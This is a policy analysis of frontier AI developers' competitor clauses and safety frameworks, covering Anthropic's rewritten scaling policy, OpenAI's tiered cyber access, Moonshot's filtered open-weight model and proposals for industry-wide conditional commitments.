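An appendix to Anthropic's policy covers cases in which competitors' conduct makes its obligations stricter. If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model or is about to develop one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it must have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment until it has that argument, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If the safety work takes six months and the nearest competitor is four months behind, the commitment to delay will end before the work is done.

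Anthropic also promises that if all competitors with highly capable models have strong safety measures, it will match their overall protection. It promises to try to adopt an individual measure that a rival has shown to be better.

Neither commitment to delay applies when a rival is close behind and has weak safeguards, the case that matters most for the marginal-risk argument. Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover, but doesn't promise to.

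Anthropic must add four items to its regular public Risk Report if it goes ahead in that situation, judges that the industry's AI systems pose a high absolute risk, and partly justifies its decision by comparing its own models with others. The items are an analysis of how its models and protections compare with competitors', an account of how the comparison affected its judgment, the benefits of continuing, and the steps it took to warn the public and encourage regulation.

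If the comparison plays a "major role", the report needs approval from the chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, and also from the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who help choose the board. This is a stronger internal check than OpenAI's clause provides. However, Anthropic decides whether the role is major, and the disclosure rule does not require it to remain more protective than its least careful rival.

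The policy also requires Anthropic to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from other developers' models. If Anthropic said that it adds only 1% to the danger, it would therefore also have to say how large it thinks the total danger is.

### When a model is "highly capable"

The appendix's commitments to delay depend on the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic considers this threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in large part because of automation. Doubling means making two years' worth of progress in one, so if models normally improve ninefold a year by Anthropic's measure, they would have to improve 81-fold in a year.

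In a filing on November 10, 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, Anthropic did not consider that model to have met it. Both statements can be true because the policy counts acceleration that Anthropic expects as well as acceleration it has observed.

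It is less clear whether the appendix now applies. Anthropic hasn't explained which future models it had in mind or when it expects them, so outsiders can't tell whether it is about to develop a highly capable model. Even if it is, the appendix requires it to delay for safety only if it also has clear evidence of a lead, or if all of its relevant competitors have strong protections.

Anthropic has nevertheless restricted itself without pointing to either condition. In November, Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the delay would give researchers time to develop new protections and that Amodei might extend it in January. Anthropic calls the policy a voluntary framework, and since April the policy has stated explicitly that the company may pause even when the rules don't require it. The 2026 rewrite thus removed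 an obligation for Anthropic to restrict itself unilaterally but left it free to do so.

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), Anthropic wants to add a policy on the speed of AI development to its safeguards for individual models. Amodei opposes stopping AI development, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

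### Karnofsky's defense of the rewrite

On the day version 3.0 came out, Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended it in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expected some readers to be upset that Anthropic was moving away from hard commitments. He wrote that the company had always been able to revise its policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. He thought people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic's commitments were more binding than they were.

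Karnofsky also argued that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold. A declaration obliged the company to have the required safeguards in place or hold the model back, so the incentive to avoid one was stronger when the safeguards were harder to build. Without lying, a company in that position could set a high standard of proof or treat ambiguous results as below the threshold.

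On February 10, 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its main threshold for AI research. It acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like", which left room for the incentive to influence the result. Anthropic still published a report on the risk of sabotage, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so it did some of the extra work without conceding that the threshold had been crossed.

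If Karnofsky is right, Anthropic should declare thresholds more readily now that doing so burdens it less. Its November announcement fits that prediction, since the company conceded the research threshold before it thought any current model had met it. But one case is weak evidence, and this one has other possible explanations. A company preparing to sell shares has legal reasons to warn investors, and Anthropic's models had improved a great deal since February.

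There are also signs that the new policy hasn't removed the incentive. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic said its progress had accelerated by less than a factor of 2, the level at which the threshold would apply. The nonprofit evaluator METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the report's private version, according to Zinner. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the threshold, although it agrees that they posed a low risk of catastrophe. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations lean toward thinking that the models hadn't crossed it. Still, with a figure this close to 2, incentives could easily sway the judgment of whether a model has crossed the threshold.

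### The critics and GovAI

Critics see the same change as Anthropic dropping its promise just as keeping it was about to require sacrifices. The 2023 policy required Anthropic to stop if a model reached the threshold before the safeguards were ready, which was valuable because outsiders could easily see whether it complied. The new plan is harder to fail because Anthropic grades itself. Chris Painter, METR's policy director, told TIME magazine that moving away from such clear thresholds could have a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm.

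The earlier payoff tables suggest another objection. A developer that publicly restricts itself first can sometimes lead its rival to follow, but one that will restrict itself only if its rival does can't. If both wait for evidence that the other is safe, neither restricts itself.

Karnofsky's reply about the old policy applies here too. Anthropic's promise was never a very credible first move, because Anthropic had reserved the right to abandon it. Rivals who had read the 2024 footnote knew that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if other developers didn't match them. Version 3.0 therefore gave up less real commitment than its critics suggest, but it also made that weakness clear to rivals who hadn't read the footnote.

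GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to make a commitment it won't follow in practice. It values the Roadmap and Risk Reports for making Anthropic more transparent, though both still rely largely on self-reporting. It worries most that other developers will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adopting similar reports. It thinks the change's net effect will depend on how Anthropic applies the policy and how others react.

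GovAI's position is persuasive because the old and new policies fail in different ways. The old policy could push Anthropic to deny that a model was dangerous, while the new one allows the company to admit the danger and proceed anyway. That admission is useful only if someone else, such as a government or customer, can act on it.

### How standards fall

A single model release can weaken safeguards across the industry if several developers have competitor clauses. Suppose four closed developers each block 95% of dangerous requests, and each may relax its safeguards if a rival lacks comparable ones. A fifth company then releases an equally capable open-weight model, which can satisfy the first condition of all four clauses at once. If each developer also assumes that the other three will relax their safeguards, it will conclude that keeping its own would protect hardly anyone. Yet together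 the four could still have blocked most dangerous requests from people who wouldn't or couldn't use the open-weight model.

Standards can also fall so slowly that no developer needs to invoke such a clause. Suppose each new release raises the total risk by 3% over the level just before it, an increase that every developer considers too small to matter. After ten releases, the risk is about 34% above its original level (1.03^10 ≈ 1.34), although no developer approved an increase of more than 3%. After 24 releases, it has roughly doubled.

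If five companies made two of the ten releases each, any one of them could truthfully say that its own models had raised the risk by only about 6%, so a moving baseline is dangerous even when every comparison is accurate. If the developers instead measured the total increase from the original level and capped it at 10%, the fourth release would break the limit by bringing the increase to 12.6%.

Under a fixed limit, once careless developers have used up the 10%, a careful one can't release even a model that adds almost no danger. Anthropic's argument against pausing alone is partly an objection to this outcome. Its disclosure rule is a compromise that lets the company go ahead but requires it to report the absolute risk. If successive reports measured risk in the same way, they could reveal a gradual rise.

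It is hard to measure consistently when the thresholds keep changing. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy set the research threshold at a model that could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Anthropic clarified the definition in April and revised it in July, so that a steady or slowing rate of progress no longer counts, even if it is much faster than it would be without AI.

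In May Anthropic also rewrote the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. The threshold is now harder to reach in one respect, because a model must be able to replace a world-leading specialist rather than just give significant help to a well-supported team. It is easier to reach in another, because the weapons need only threaten damage comparable to that of COVID-19, rather than far greater damage. Anthropic records such changes in a public log, and better definitions may well justify them, but the changes make it difficult to compare risk assessments from year to year.

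### Has anyone used a clause?

No developer appears to have publicly invoked a competitor clause to weaken its safeguards. Anthropic's new policy prepares for a situation in which careful developers pause while others continue without strong protections, but the company wrote in both February and July 2026 that this had not yet happened. OpenAI responded with stronger safeguards when it put Astra in its Critical category, and it justified the gpt-oss release mainly by the models' limited abilities.

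By July 2026, OpenAI could make a case for using its clause in cybersecurity. Early that year it had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model with High hacking ability, as a precaution, and the open-weight GLM-5.2 had since roughly matched that model on UK AISI's narrow tasks. But OpenAI would also have had to show that relaxing its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, which would have been difficult because its newer models were much better at hacking than GLM-5.2.

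The absence of announcements is less reassuring for Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. A company that compares its model with existing tools when rating its risk can report that the model is below the threshold without invoking a competitor clause. Unless it also publishes the baseline it used, outsiders can't tell whether the model was harmless or a rival had already released something just as dangerous.

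## Whether rivals undercut, follow or agree

Developers wrote competitor clauses because they expected some rivals to be careless, but rivals' behavior has been more mixed. A rival that adopts similar safeguards may be copying the first developer, obeying a government or reacting to its own test results. The first developer's restriction also made the rival's model safer only if the rival was copying it.

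### Biology: OpenAI restricted two months later

In July 2025, about two months after Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run programs for its user. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent system card* treats the launch as High capability in biology and chemistry.

OpenAI's reasoning and safeguards were similar to Anthropic's. According to a passage quoted in AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*, OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and it called its decision precautionary. Fortune (2025) reported that the model would refuse requests that might help someone produce a biological weapon, and that other systems would flag suspicious requests for expert review.

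Regulation probably wasn't the main reason, since lawmakers built on the companies' frameworks. OpenAI's test results don't fully explain the decision either, because the agent did about as well as o3 on tests of dangerous abilities, and OpenAI had rated o3 below High. Perhaps OpenAI thought that the agent's tools made it more useful to an attacker than the tests could show. It may also have found it harder to give its model the benefit of the doubt once Anthropic had refused to do so for its own.

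Still, two months is very little time to copy a whole system of safeguards, and OpenAI had published the rule it was following before Anthropic acted, in April 2025. GovAI notes that many companies modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's. Rivals therefore probably did most of their imitating earlier, when they wrote their rules, and each company then decided when its rules applied by judging its own models.

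Google gave its own warning on August 1, 2025, with its *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025). According to The Decoder, Google's review found that the model might have reached an early-warning threshold for helping poorly resourced groups develop CBRN weapons. This was a weaker concession than OpenAI's, because an alert means that a model may be approaching a dangerous level, while a High rating requires safeguards. The warning does not necessarily mean that Google had protections comparable to ASL-3 in place at that time. Google had said that it might not adopt some of its protocols unless other developers adopted similar ones, but that excuse was much weaker by August because two of its main rivals had acted.

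OpenAI gave gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model in GPT-5, the same biology rating as ChatGPT agent. In February 2026 it was still applying the safeguards to its recent models, including its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex. By then Moonshot had released Kimi K2 Thinking, which beat Claude Opus 4 on graduate-level science questions. OpenAI and Anthropic both kept their biology safeguards, though a developer that accepted the marginal-risk argument might have loosened its own in response to Moonshot's release.

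### Hacking: a partial undercut

Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026 that it didn't plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. Instead, it gave the model to 11 outside launch partners, including Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). Anthropic believed only the most skilled people could still beat such models at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic also expected other developers to have similar models soon.

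OpenAI had a rival to Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5, about two weeks later. According to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026), GPT-5.5 completed UK AISI's 32-step simulated attack in 2 of 10 runs and Mythos Preview, the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10. Ten runs each are too few to show which model is better at this attack, but Mythos Preview was clearly better at building exploits in CAISI's tests.

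Anyone could use GPT-5.5, but OpenAI limited what most people could do with it. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access and gives examples of how the model responds at each level when a user asks for an attack based on a published flaw.

| Level | Who can use it | Response in OpenAI's examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Anyone | Refuses to write the exploit and offers help with detection and repair |
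| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber | Verified defenders | Writes the exploit, but won't use it on a live target |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Defenders of critical infrastructure, in a limited preview | Builds a tool for attacking a live target and tries it on a test system |

OpenAI designed the first version of GPT-5.5-Cyber to be more willing than GPT-5.5 to help with hacking, not much better at it. It still blocks some requests from approved users, such as requests for help stealing passwords.

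Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from everyone outside the program, including people with harmless uses for it, while OpenAI withheld only the dangerous functions of GPT-5.5. An outsider could misuse Mythos Preview only by getting access through a vetted organization or stealing the weights, whereas an ordinary customer could misuse GPT-5.5 by getting past its safeguards or tricking OpenAI into granting trusted access. OpenAI therefore undercut Anthropic, although by much less than if it had released GPT-5.5 without safeguards. OpenAI also had a model of this class on general sale for almost seven weeks before Anthropic did.

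But OpenAI had launched Trusted Access before Mythos Preview, on February 5, together with GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated High for hacking. In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), OpenAI predicted that many developers would soon offer models good at hacking, including open-weight ones. The marginal-risk argument starts from the same prediction, but OpenAI concluded that defenders should get its most capable models first, not that safeguards were pointless.

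Anthropic's announcement may have affected when OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber. *OpenAI Counters Anthropic’s Mythos With GPT-5.4-Cyber Launch*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that OpenAI introduced the model a week later, initially for vetted security companies, organizations and researchers. A week is probably too short to develop such a model, but long enough to bring an announcement forward.

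Anthropic then moved closer to OpenAI's approach. In June it released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards and kept Mythos 5 for selected organizations, much like OpenAI's existing two-tier system, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). In October it introduced three levels of access for security professionals. Anthropic had planned from the start to sell models of this class widely once its safeguards were good enough, so it wasn't simply copying OpenAI.

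Rivals also have an ordinary business reason to copy a restriction that makes customers compete for access. Axios reported that organizations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new members in June.

Google's choices are harder to connect with Anthropic's. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* records that the model reached Google's alert threshold for hacking but not its critical level, which suggests Google was responding to its own tests.

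From June, the US government influenced access more than either company's example did. Its export controls made both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 unavailable, and Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a group of US organizations only after the government approved. When OpenAI previewed its GPT-5.6 models, the strongest of which was comparable to Mythos, only users the government selected could try them, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. Government pressure explains that limited release much better than imitation does.

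### Open weights: Kimi K3.1 Pro

An open-weight developer can't use access levels, so it has to limit the model's abilities before releasing it.

Moonshot removed material about hacking from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced on October 24, 2026, and from the simulated environments where the model practices. It kept material about general programming. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). K3.1 Pro was still better at hacking than its predecessor, Kimi K3.

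The filtering doesn't seem to have hurt Moonshot's model much in other areas. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports a score of 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 (66.4%) and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (58.2%). Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by giving Kimi K3 a large amount of further training, so the new model presumably kept anything K3 had already learned about hacking. That may be why the filtering didn't have a larger effect.

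Moonshot showed restraint, since it could have published a model that was better at hacking. It said it aimed not to release open weights that would extend the "absolute frontier of cyber capability". Despite the word "absolute", this is a marginal-risk rule whose baseline moves with rivals' releases. If a rival releases a model that is better at hacking, the rule lets Moonshot publish one just as good, even if software is no better defended than before.

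The rule is especially loose if the frontier includes closed models. Anthropic offers Mythos 5.1 only to vetted organizations, so a downloadable model almost as good at hacking would give most attackers an ability they couldn't get before, even though it wouldn't extend the frontier. OpenAI used a stricter comparison for gpt-oss, considering whether the release would advance what existing open-weight models could do.

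Chinese regulation may explain Moonshot's decision better than Anthropic's example does. The week before the announcement, China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting exports of tools that use AI to find vulnerabilities. Moonshot must have done most of the filtering before the proposal came out, but it may have expected something similar. Test results gave Moonshot less reason to act, because they had shown Kimi K3 far behind the leading American models at hacking.

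Moonshot published the weights on the hosting site Hugging Face in early November, as planned, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). No one had independently verified the model's hacking scores when Moonshot announced it. Anyone can now check those scores, but can also train the model on the material that Moonshot left out. The filtering protects people only if restoring the lost ability is difficult or expensive, and Moonshot's two scores don't show whether it is.

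### What a conditional commitment needs

In all these cases, each developer decided for itself. Under a conditional commitment, each would instead promise to restrict if enough others do. This suits an assurance game, because no developer has to restrict until enough others have promised to do the same.

The developers first need a participation threshold, the number of members at which the promises take effect. In an example with five equal developers and the stakes from the earlier payoff tables, each developer gains 5 if all the harm is prevented and loses 2 by restricting, and no customers leave.

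| Developers that restrict | Each member's gain if blocked misusers give up | Each member's gain if they all move to a holdout |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | −2 |
| 3 | 1 | −2 |
| 4 | 2 | −2 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 |

If blocked misusers give up, an agreement that takes effect once three of the five companies join leaves every member better off than if nobody restricted. When exactly three have joined, none of them wants to leave, because the agreement would collapse and the leaver's gain would fall from 1 to 0. But the two holdouts gain 3 each without restricting anything. Requiring all five to join prevents this free-riding but lets any one company block the agreement. If blocked misusers all move to a holdout, the agreement works only if all five must join.

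An agreement therefore has to cover open-weight developers. Otherwise the closed developers could all keep their promises and anyone could still download a model with the dangerous ability. Clark points out that most AI policy ideas rely on a few companies that can screen requests and check their customers' identities. An open-weight developer would need a different obligation that applies before release, such as filtering its training data, delaying the release, or not publishing models above a fixed level of ability.

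Members also need to verify that the others are keeping their promises. They can test a rival's public models but not those it uses only internally. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed a US standards body similar to the American financial industry's self-regulator. Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release, according to Clark, and the process could become formal once it proved effective. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for a law requiring frontier developers to have at least one independent evaluator publish a review of their tests and risk reports. Either arrangement would make promises easier to check, though American rules might not apply to Moonshot or Z.ai.

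Competition law is a further obstacle, because American and European rules restrict agreements between competitors to limit what they sell. A joint refusal to help people make biological weapons would probably be easy to defend. Agreeing to delay new models would be riskier, because customers would have to wait for better products and the companies would face less pressure to compete. The legal risk is probably lower if a government sets the standard, or if each company publishes its own policy without negotiating with the others.

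### What developers have promised so far

Anthropic's safety policy includes a modest conditional commitment. If Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor's safeguards are more effective, it will make a significant effort to match them, provided it can do so at comparable cost. One competitor is enough to trigger this commitment, and Anthropic made it without negotiating with anyone, so it probably raises few problems under competition law.

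The promise also gives rivals a reason to go first, since Anthropic might follow. However, Anthropic decides for itself whether the evidence is strong enough, and rivals keep some safeguards secret. Under the cost condition, Anthropic could also decline to match a measure that is cheap for a rival but expensive for Anthropic. Nor can the promise make up for an open-weight developer's lack of safeguards.

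If every developer only promises to match the others, they may all wait for each other, so the safeguards they start with matter a lot. GovAI observes that Anthropic's old policy was to start with strong safeguards, which it could weaken if rivals didn't adopt similar ones, while its new policy is to start with weaker safeguards and add more if other companies do or if Anthropic has a clear lead.

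Anthropic wants the whole industry to act together on slowing AI development. Mowshowitz reads its October S-1 as saying that the company will accept embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside it, whatever its rivals do. The rest of its plan for pacing development would have to apply across the industry. This division makes sense in one respect, because the evaluators could provide the verification that a joint slowdown would need.

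But "across the industry" leaves unclear how many developers must take part. If it means all of them, the least willing one can block a slowdown, and that could easily be an open-weight developer in another country. A joint slowdown is also the kind of agreement most likely to need a government's help to comply with competition law. Anthropic has already done more than this position requires by delaying a frontier model in November without waiting for its rivals to do the same.

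The Paris Call of November 9, 2026 is a joint declaration by governments and AI companies. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) reported that six countries and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, signed it, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026) reported that it remained open to new signers, and a list the Dutch government published the next day also included Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone.

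In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), developers promised to disclose their models' known risks and to build ways of shutting down models under their control, including during training and internal use. These promises apply however many companies sign. Companies could accept them without assurances from Google or Meta partly because the declaration sets no shared limits on risk. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration is too weak.

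The verification provisions are uneven. Developers agreed to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". But the signers agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. If they do, companies' safeguards will be easier to compare, and Anthropic's matching promise requires such comparisons.

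The text doesn't mention competition law. Sharing warnings about serious incidents, as the signers intend, probably carries little legal risk, but a later agreement to limit releases would need more care.

On open weights, developers only acknowledged the risk that people will remove a model's safeguards and that it is important to address this without losing the benefits of open development. Moonshot and Z.ai did not sign, but Hugging Face, which hosts the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, did. If hosting companies agreed not to carry models above a certain level of danger, they could make those models harder to find even when the developers had promised nothing, though Moonshot could still publish the files elsewhere.
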